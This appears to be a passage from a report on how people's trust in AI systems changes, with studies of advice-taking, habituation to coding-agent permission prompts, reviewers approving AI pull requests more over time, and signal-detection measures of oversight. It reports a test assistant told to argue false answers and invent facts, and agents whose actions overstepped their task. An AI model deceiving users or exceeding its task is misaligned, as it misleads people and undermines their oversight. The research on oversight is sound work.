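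This group's baseline trust changed faster after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right answers (0.29). The pattern was reversed in the group whose AI was underconfident, with rates of 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after right answers. So failures don't always weigh more than successes. People seem to learn most from whichever outcome best corrects the impression they get from the AI's stated confidence. It is reasonable to assume that failures weigh more when a system is overconfident, but that may be wrong for a system that users initially underrate.

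Some people didn't learn when the confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% still correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who didn't learn had started with much the same beliefs as those who did, but they hardly changed how they interpreted the AI's confidence. The experiment also made learning easier than it usually is at work, because the AI followed the same pattern throughout and someone who understood it perfectly could have correctly judged 97% of the answers.

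### Averages hide users who don't react

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions found that people's estimates of the AI's accuracy moved only about half as far as they should have. In a second paper on the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they found that 67.3% of the 7,200 estimates hadn't changed from the one before. When estimates did change, the size of the change was 95% of what Bayes' rule predicts. The average of about half therefore combined many estimates that stayed the same with a smaller number that moved by roughly the right amount.

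The 95% figure is probably too favorable, because it covers only cases in which people reacted visibly. Someone whose estimate didn't change may still have learned something. In the previous section's example, a right answer should raise an estimate of 70% by only three points, so someone who rounds to the nearest ten would report no change.

People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. Errors also prompted changes slightly more often than successes did, even when both were equally surprising. But some participants never changed their estimate in 30 trials. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. For everyone else, this gap fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The participants who never changed their estimate had seen outcomes that were just as surprising, so a lack of evidence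 doesn't explain the difference.

A model with no updating best described 36% of the sequences of estimates that Biswas and colleagues classified, but many people fitted it in one task and not in another. Deployers therefore shouldn't divide staff permanently into those who learn and those who don't. They should expect most users to show no reaction to most errors, and a few to react strongly. A five-point fall in a department's average trust could mean that everyone is slightly more cautious, or that one person in ten has lost half their trust.

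### Five conversations with a reliable or unreliable assistant

In all of these studies people learned the outcomes quickly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and people got only about half right.

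Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an assistant that argued for answers the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was always wrong. The assistant agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth, it always disagreed, so that the researchers could see whether its earlier record affected how many people adopted its answer.

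| Experiment | Participants' confidence in their own last answer | Feedback after each question | Adopted a helpful assistant's answer | Adopted a mixed assistant's answer | Adopted an unhelpful assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations (106 students) | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
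| 3, conversations (97 students) | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 online adults) | about 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The four figures in the paper's abstract (67%, 21%, 38% and 48%) cover only the last question in the half of Experiment 3 where students had conversations with the assistant, though the abstract presents them as if they summed up all four experiments. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people without feedback preferred the worse assistant, or that they could tell the two apart. Experiment 2 had the same result. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, while Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

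For the last question of Experiment 3, the researchers chose the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% of those with the helpful assistant gave up their correct answer. They had some reason to, because the assistant had already disagreed with them twice on questions they felt sure about and had been right both times. Feedback made students better at following an assistant's record, but it also made them more likely to be misled when a good assistant made a mistake.

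Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. The high starting point is clear from Experiment 4, where 83% of people adopted GPT-5's answer the first time they disagreed with it, compared with 50% for a human adviser. But a good record seems to build trust too, at least when people know about it. In Experiment 3, the helpful assistant persuaded 29 percentage points more students with feedback than without. In Experiment 4, people were more likely to give way to a helpful AI on the last question (90%) than people in the mixed group were on the first (74%), although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

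Human advisers in Experiment 4 gained little from a good record. On the last question, 51% of people adopted a helpful human's answer and 45% a mixed one's, a difference that could be chance. The human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, which may have cancelled the benefit of being right. For AI advisers with the same records, the shares were 90% and 55%. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast and then avoided the model. Errors seem to reduce reliance on an AI most when people expect a lot from it and get prompt feedback.

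Experiment 3 also tested hints that gave the assistant's answer with no argument. Without feedback, 19% of students adopted a helpful hint and 16% an unhelpful one. Conversations were much more persuasive, so replacing a short recommendation with a chatbot may make users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

### Knowing about errors without acting on them

After Experiment 1, participants rated how often the assistant had said wrong things, from 1 to 7. The unhelpful assistant scored 5.6 and the helpful one 3.0. Participants rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful assistant's advice in a real situation at only 2.5, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer on the last question.

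The choice of question explains much of this apparently irrational result. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one of those the participant felt least sure about. Average confidence on these questions was 21%, on a scale where the researchers treated 0% as a pure guess. That corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right, so by the researchers' calculation about 40% of people would have switched answers by chance. The switching rate was 61% with the unhelpful assistant, 21 percentage points above that level, and 95% with the helpful assistant, 55 points above it.

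The running count also helps judge whether users should follow the assistant. A user who starts with a trust of 0.80, based on 8 successes and 2 failures, still has a trust of 0.57 after four errors of weight 1. That is slightly below the 60% chance that the user's own answer is right, so following the assistant would be only a small mistake. If each error has a weight of 3, trust falls to 0.36 and the user should clearly ignore the assistant.

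Participants resisted bad advice more when they were confident in their own answers. On the fourth question, one of those they had felt most confident about, only 35% of those who disagreed with the unhelpful assistant adopted its answer. On the last question in Experiment 3, where participants were 95% confident, the figure was 21%, which could be no more than chance. Users are therefore most likely to accept poor advice where they know least, which is also where they have the most reason to ask for it.

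Even so, participants did not fully act on what they knew about the assistant's errors. They rated the assistant after learning the answer to the last question, so they may have thought better of it while they were deciding. But people in Experiment 2, who got no feedback, also rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, and still followed both equally. On the first question they discussed, those who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 88% of the time when it was true and 54% when it was false. They could sometimes recognise a bad argument, but this didn't make them more sceptical of the next one. If staff say in a survey that they know the AI makes mistakes, that is therefore poor evidence that they will catch those mistakes.

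Jones and colleagues' experiments have several limits:

- Participants had five short conversations in one session. In Experiment 1 these lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so the results may not apply to people who use an assistant for months.
- The first three experiments used psychology students at one US university, who earned nothing extra for being right. Experiment 4 used a broader sample of adults, but all of them got feedback. The finding that people can't adjust without feedback therefore rests on the students.
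- The same three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired.
- The researchers instructed the AI to argue for its assigned answer and allowed it to invent facts. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may hedge, or back down when the user objects. Across all four experiments, the AI backed down in only 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer.

An assistant that is wrong four times out of four is also an extreme case. If people don't notice that record without feedback, they seem even less likely to notice whether an assistant is right 95% or 90% of the time.

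### Which kinds of work provide feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to arrive. The results of a job application or a business decision depend on many things besides the advice, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. Even in work that provides feedback, people may find out about one type of error quickly and another slowly.

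| Use | What users often find out quickly | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | That an alarm was false, once they reach the bedside | A missed problem, until the patient gets worse |
| Coding assistant | That the code doesn't run | A security flaw in code that does run |
| AI scribe | A wrong statement, if the doctor rereads the note straight away | An omission that nobody notices |
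| Cancer screening | That a warning was false, after further tests | A missed cancer, for months or years |
| Career advice | Very little | Whether other advice would have worked better |

Users' choices also affect what they learn about a system's accuracy. They often never find out that an answer they rejected was right, though they may eventually suffer the consequences of accepting a wrong one. Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study saw whether each answer was right and still kept betting cautiously. Someone who stops using a system no longer sees its successes, so in the running-count model their trust can't recover.

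The table applies the running count to a system that is right 90% of the time. It shows how much the level at which trust would settle depends on which outcomes the user discovers. The figures are again illustrative.

| What the user discovers | Trust if failures count as 1 | Trust if failures count as 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One error in ten, while the other errors pass for successes | 0.99 | 0.97 |
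| Half the errors, but only one success in 20 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The second row could describe someone who asks an assistant about unfamiliar subjects and acts on the answers. The third could describe a manager who hears about AI-written letters mainly when customers complain. Both face a 10% error rate, but the person asking questions is likely to accept too much, while the manager is likely to reject too much. A deployer therefore can't predict the type of failure from the error rate alone.

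A single system can lead the same person to reject good output and overlook bad output. Radiologists who use a screening AI may learn within weeks that many of its warnings were false, but learn about its misses only years later, if at all. They could come to distrust its warnings more than they should and trust it too much when it gives none.

A deployer can estimate what users will discover by sampling the system's known errors and working out who would have noticed each one and how soon. Doing the same for correct outputs that users rejected will show whether users have any way to learn that they were too cautious.

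## Foreseeing when repeated approval weakens scrutiny

Nearly every request from an AI agent is harmless, so people often start approving them without looking. They may have judged, sometimes correctly, that the requests are rarely worth reading, as can happen with hospital alarms. Or they may have habituated, meaning that their response has weakened after seeing many requests without consequence, whether or not they think the requests are important.

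### Habituation to security warnings

The most detailed evidence on habituation concerns security warnings, such as a browser's message that a website may be dangerous. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports two experiments, one in a brain scanner and one on people's own phones.

Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. A habit is an action people perform automatically because it has been rewarded before, such as clicking "OK" to get back to work. Habituation happens earlier, at the stage of attention, and needs neither an action nor a reward. In the theory they use, the brain compares each new sight with a stored model of earlier ones. If the two are similar, it responds less and relies on the model. People aren't aware of this, so asking them whether they still pay attention to warnings is a poor way to detect habituation.

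In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each, and rated how serious each one was. The images included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed each time, for example by gaining a red background or shaking.

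Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings recurred. The researchers also showed people ordinary software images they had never seen before, which let them separate this effect from tiredness. People's eyes stopped at fewer points on each warning, averaging 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the last. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* reprints the abstract of an earlier study by the same group, which found a large drop in visual processing at only the second viewing.

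People's attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight. They made an estimated 0.76 fewer eye stops on the fourth viewing of a day than on the first, and recovered about 0.37 by the next morning, leaving roughly half of each day's loss. They still rated the warnings as more serious than the ordinary software images, so they had not concluded that warnings were trivial.

People don't see warnings at that rate in ordinary life, so the second experiment used a more natural setting. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded three little-known apps each weekday from an online store and ranked them. The researchers ran the store but pretended not to. They told students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card, and tested them on this rule beforehand. Students who broke it too often could lose their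 course credit.

| Permission warnings | Refused risky apps at the start | Refused risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same (55 people) | 87% | 55% |
| Changed appearance (47 people) | 87% | 76% |

Students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and about a third were for risky apps, so habituation doesn't require frequent prompts or a very low share of real problems.

Some of the decline could reflect judgement, because students who installed a risky app suffered no harm and those who refused one had to find another. But this was true of both groups, which differed only in how their warnings looked, so a belief that the risk was small can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them at the end. That belief could explain some of the 11-point drop in the group whose warnings changed, as could boredom with a three-week chore. When the study ended, students rated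 their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. They may partly have been repeating what the researchers had taught them, but they had clearly not forgotten the rule.

Vance and colleagues' statistical model allows a rough estimate of how fast compliance fell. If *q* is the probability that a student refuses a risky app and *n* is the number of warnings already seen, then for warnings that always look the same

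ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*.

The formula gives 89% at the start, 80% after 25 warnings, 68% after 50 and 54% after 71, the number the average student saw in three weeks. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, though that estimate is imprecise. A developer whose agent asks permission 50 times a day would see 71 requests in a day and a half. The formula is based on students installing phone apps, so its percentages won't be right for developers, but it suggests that scrutiny could weaken within days of deployment rather than months.

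### Complacency and steady reliability

People can also stop checking a system that never interrupts them. Researchers call this complacency, and it develops after automation has worked steadily for some time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants do a tracking task and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This inattention did not appear when they had only the gauges to watch.

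*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

| | Habituation | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical situation | The user answers the same kind of prompt many times | The user is supposed to watch a system that works by itself |
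| What produces it | Repetition of a similar stimulus | Steady reliability, together with other work to do |
| What the user fails to do | Take in what the prompt says | Look at the system often enough |
| What reduced it in experiments | A break, or a change in appearance | Reliability that varied, or no competing task |

Like ignoring alerts, not watching a reliable system is a mistake only when the failure rate and the harm from a failure justify checking it more often.

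The distinction between habituation and complacency matters for AI agents because users can often choose which risk they face. A developer who answers every permission prompt may habituate to the prompts, while one who turns them off has to notice problems by watching the agent and so risks complacency instead.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic is an AI company, and Claude Code is its coding agent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving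 it did no damage.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation would produce that decline, but the decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who met the command late may have differed from the others from the start. For example, people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they could make up more of the late group even if nobody's attention changed during the session.

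About 83% of testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts in that session, which is more worrying than the decline. Some may have grown used to such prompts in earlier work. Others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, or may not have understood the command. The automated check that Anthropic tested alongside them blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that most were recognisably dangerous, though some testers may have lacked the knowledge to see this.

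Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that its automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and a low human catch rate supports that decision. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Developers whose own files are at stake may read prompts more carefully, but they may also have deadlines and nobody evaluating them, so the experiment may have made people look either more or less careless than usual.

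If the figures did apply at work, tiredness over a session would make little difference. In the example from the start of this report, an agent proposes something harmful about once every ten working days. A user who catches 17% of harmful requests would approve one about every 12 working days, and a user who catches 5% would approve one about every 10.5. A deployer who thinks the problem is only fatigue would try to keep users as alert as they were at the beginning of the day, but most of them were already missing the dangerous command then.

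### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which it considers high enough to suggest that many are clicking by reflex. But if only one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. At that rate, users who reject 3% are rejecting more than safety alone requires, presumably because they often object to an action for other reasons.

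The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are still willing to say no when they have something to consider. The contrast could come from habituation, since prompts are frequent and look alike, while plans are rarer and more varied. It could also come from reasoned judgement, because a plan can be wrong in many important ways, such as solving the wrong problem, while most commands are routine steps in work the user has already agreed to.

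The rule for checking alerts described earlier in this report can show when approving without reading is reasonable. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and always reveals a harmful request. If one request in 500 is harmful, the user spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, reading prompts for each one caught. Reading every prompt is worthwhile if a harmful action would, on average, be worse than losing that much time. Skipping the prompts could therefore be reasonable for a developer working on a disposable copy of a project, but not for one whose agent can delete a company's production database.

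Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users chose to do this, so habituation can't directly explain it, though annoyance at the prompts may have led them to it. The users who still see prompts are therefore a selected group, and a deployer can't infer anything about the rest from their approval rate.

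### Reviewing AI-written code over several months

Permission prompts take seconds, but people also approve larger pieces of work. On the code-sharing site GitHub, developers and AI agents submit proposed changes called pull requests, and a reviewer can approve one, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The study put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

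| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a tenth is fewer than two. Comparing the first and second halves is a better guide to how much a given person is likely to change, and between those, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

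Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general by looking at human-written pull requests in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of these and 30.7% of the agents' pull requests. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, while approval of the agents' work was about ten points higher. The comparison with human work makes general leniency unlikely, though it covers reviewers as a group and doesn't track how each person reviewed both kinds of work. Easier reviews don't seem to explain the change either, since the agents' pull requests had not become noticeably smaller.

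Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations:

- **Trust calibration.** Reviewers have seen that the agents' code is usually good, and reasonably approve more of it.
- **Workload.** Reviewers have a growing backlog and eventually resolve it by approving. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but reviews that took longer were not reliably more likely to end in approval.
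- **Habituation.** Reviewers inspect less after many experiences in which nothing went wrong.

They favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation because comments fell as approvals rose. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who were only calibrating their trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

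Fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers paid less attention. Reviewers mostly comment on a line when they see something wrong with it, so a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, and the reviewers who received the most improved code would show the largest change in both, producing the correlation without any loss of attention. Time spent reading the code would be better evidence, but the recorded waiting time also includes the hours before a reviewer opened the pull request.

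Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that all four main agents were updated during 2025. They found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code is not the whole explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer did 17 reviews, so the two are difficult to separate.

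A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing measure. Suppose that reviewers approve half of all good pull requests at first sight and 5% of bad ones. If 51% of pull requests are good, they will approve 28% overall. The approval rate could then rise to 42% in either of two ways:

| | Share of pull requests that are good | Bad pull requests approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
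| At the start | 51% | 5% | 28% |
| Later, if the code improves | 82% | 5% | 42% |
| Later, if scrutiny weakens | 51% | 34% | 42% |

In the first case reviewers are as careful as before, and in the second they let through nearly seven times as many bad changes. These figures are illustrative. Distinguishing the two cases requires either an independent check of the code or planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

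### Experienced users who approve more and interrupt more

Some evidence suggests that people who approve more actions are still supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how use of Claude Code changes with experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
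| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action.

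The rise in interruptions is evidence against the view that users simply become steadily less attentive, but the rise is modest. In a session with 20 turns, it means about two interruptions instead of one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some increase would happen even if attention stayed the same, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by rejecting one and have to interrupt instead.

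Anthropic's own model classified users' reasons for interrupting an agent in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Interrupting works well against a mistaken approach that takes ten minutes to carry out, but it will rarely stop a command that deletes files in under a second. Users can therefore be very good at keeping an agent on task while offering little protection against the rare harmful action.

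The comparison has other weaknesses. Users who had bad experiences may have quit early, so those who remain may always have been more comfortable with the agent. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users were probably just changing a setting they had disliked from the start. Still, giving an agent more freedom can be justified when the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

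### What developers say about their own approvals

In autumn 2026, Salerno and colleagues surveyed developers about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people become habituated without noticing and tend to describe themselves as careful. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

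These answers are hard to reconcile with an experiment in which only 13.6% of people caught a dangerous command. The two groups were different, so the gap doesn't prove that developers were exaggerating. Someone can also read a command attentively and still not see what it will do. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

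The interviews also contain examples of both reasons for approving without looking. One developer described clicking through repeated prompts without examining them closely, which sounds like habituation. Another reasoned that an agent no longer saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third did read each request before approving it, and found this exhausting.

In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is evidence of judgement, because developers who were merely habituated to the prompts would not distinguish between them so clearly. It also suggests that users are most likely to miss harmful requests that look routine and arrive when expected. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised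 a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the 203 developers they surveyed often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers intervened for much the same reasons as Claude Code's users. About 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The lower figure doesn't show that developers overlooked risky commands, since they may have had fewer occasions to stop them.

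Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

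These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show that awareness makes anyone careless or that any developer's care declined. They still give deployers reason to doubt that well-informed staff doing important work will keep reading prompts. Scrutiny may also be weakest among the people whose agents do the most, because developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review. These developers were no more likely than others to use safeguards that might compensate.

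## Telling over-rejection, desensitisation and justified distrust apart

When reviewers start approving more of an AI's output, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking it. Most organisations can easily measure approval rates, usage and survey responses, but the same change in any of these can have a good cause or a bad one, so a deployer also needs to know which outputs were right.

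### Why the usual figures mislead

A high approval rate can mean that the system is good or that the user is inattentive, which is why the permission-prompt and code-review results were so hard to interpret. Falling use is just as ambiguous. If the insurance clerk described earlier stopped using the AI for her 20 complex claims, her usage would fall by a fifth and she would save time. Her usage would fall by the same amount if she stopped using it for 20 routine claims instead, but she would lose time.

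Surveys can suggest that a system's accuracy is changing when it isn't. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, ran three experiments with systems whose accuracy never changed. People who checked the objects a system had found in images thought it was getting worse, while people who checked how it had classified texts thought it was getting better. In the image task, people who corrected the system's outlines rated it as less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Asking users to fix errors may therefore lower their opinion of the system.

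People's opinions of a system can also differ from how they use it. For example, Jones and colleagues' participants often followed an assistant they rated as frequently wrong. Researchers can use a survey to explain why users behave as they do, but they still need a record of users' decisions.

Users can change how they make decisions without a measurable change in their overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, which changed the mix of their mistakes. In two of the three groups with recommendations, people also needed less evidence in the last ten sets than in the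 first ten. This may be partly because feedback stopped after the first ten, but people without recommendations showed no such change.

### Measuring users in four steps

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and that the system has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that this doesn't show whether the staff catch errors. The alternative is to test them, which takes money and expertise. It also requires a right answer to compare their decisions with, and for some problems, such as unfairness, people may not agree on one. Where there is a right answer, a deployer can proceed as follows:

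1. **Establish the true error rate on a sample.** Qualified people should judge a random sample of outputs without knowing what the user decided. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging every override and the reasons for it. Such a log is useful, but it leaves out the errors that users accepted. To save work, an auditor can check all the rejected outputs and a random quarter of the accepted ones, then multiply the counts from the accepted ones by four.
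2. **Record the four outcomes.** Count how many right and how many wrong outputs the user accepted and rejected.
3. **Compute discrimination and criterion.** These separate how well users recognise errors from how ready they are to reject output.
4. **Follow the same users over time.** A single measurement can't show that anyone's attention has declined.

Signal detection theory, which this report used earlier to describe alarms, provides the two numbers for the third step. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs that a user rejects and *F* is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, then

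*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A *d′* of 0 means the user rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and a higher value means the user is better at telling them apart. A lower *c* means the user is more inclined to reject outputs. Some researchers reverse the sign of *c*, so published figures can be compared only when the sign convention is the same.

If a user rejects all or none of the outputs in a group, *z* is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of outputs rejected and 1 to the total number of outputs in the group.

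### Four ways to review the same 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI produces 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. The table shows a user's initial decisions and three ways those decisions might later change.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Share approved | Decisions correct | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 90 | 84% | 88% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| More rejection | 92 | 306 | 60% | 69% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
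| More leniency | 40 | 18 | 94% | 92% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Lost attention | 30 | 90 | 88% | 84% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When the user pays less attention, the approval rate rises by only four points, but 70 errors get through instead of 30. The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide, because someone who approved everything without looking would be correct 90% of the time, which is better than the baseline.

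A user who has shifted toward rejection can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before but needs less evidence to reject one. If this shift is a mistake, the user needs to learn how often the rejected outputs were right and what was lost by rejecting them. Training in spotting errors would not correct it. A user who has become more lenient needs more evidence to reject an output, and the remedy is to show them which errors they accepted and what harm those errors did.

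A user who has lost attention rejects as many right outputs as before but far fewer wrong ones. Telling this user to be stricter would catch some more errors but also cause many more false rejections. The remedy has to improve the checking, for example by giving the user fewer items, more time or better evidence. The value of *c* also rises in this case, so a deployer who looked only at *c* might mistake this pattern for leniency.

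*d′* can fall even when the user is as careful as ever, for example if an update removes the AI's obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the person overseeing a system has access to the signs of a problem and whether they can detect them. One way to check whether the user stopped paying attention is to give them a short batch of the errors they missed, mixed with correct outputs, and tell them that some are wrong. A user who now finds the errors probably wasn't looking closely before, while one who still can't find them needs better information or training.

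Desensitised users will often be both more lenient and less attentive. If the baseline user read only half the outputs and approved the rest unread, they would reject 35 wrong outputs and 45 right ones. Their *d′* would fall to 1.3 and their *c* would rise to 1.0.

Real data can also show both too much rejection and poor discrimination. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with people's own answers, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% if it was right. Those averages imply a *d′* of only about 0.4 and a *c* of about −0.6. The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements, so people would have done better on average by always accepting its advice.

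The best remedy differed between the datasets. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so they could have gained much only by getting better at telling when the AI was wrong.

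A deployer should calculate *d′* and *c* for each user before averaging them. Suppose half of a department changes to the "more rejection" pattern and the other half to "more leniency". Together they reject 66% of wrong outputs and 18% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.3. The department seems to have become worse at recognising errors, although every member still has a *d′* of 1.8. Following the same people over time also helps distinguish changes in behaviour from staff turnover, because the average approval rate will rise if the most sceptical users leave, even if nobody has changed.

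### When a change in criterion is a mistake

The numbers *d′* and *c* describe what a user does, but they don't show whether the user should do it. That depends on the costs and the error rate, as in the rule given at the start of this report. If *e* is the system's error rate, *A* is the cost of accepting a wrong output and *R* is the cost of rejecting a right one, the best criterion is

*c* = ln[((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (*R* / *A*)] / *d′*.

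This follows from a more general formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which also includes the benefits of correct decisions.

With a 10% error rate, the lenient user's criterion is close to ideal if accepting a wrong output is about as harmful as rejecting a right one. The baseline is close to ideal if accepting a wrong output is about 4.5 times as harmful, and the "more rejection" pattern if it is about 22 times as harmful. But lost attention is worse than the baseline however harmful each mistake is, because the user accepts 40 more wrong outputs without rejecting fewer right ones.

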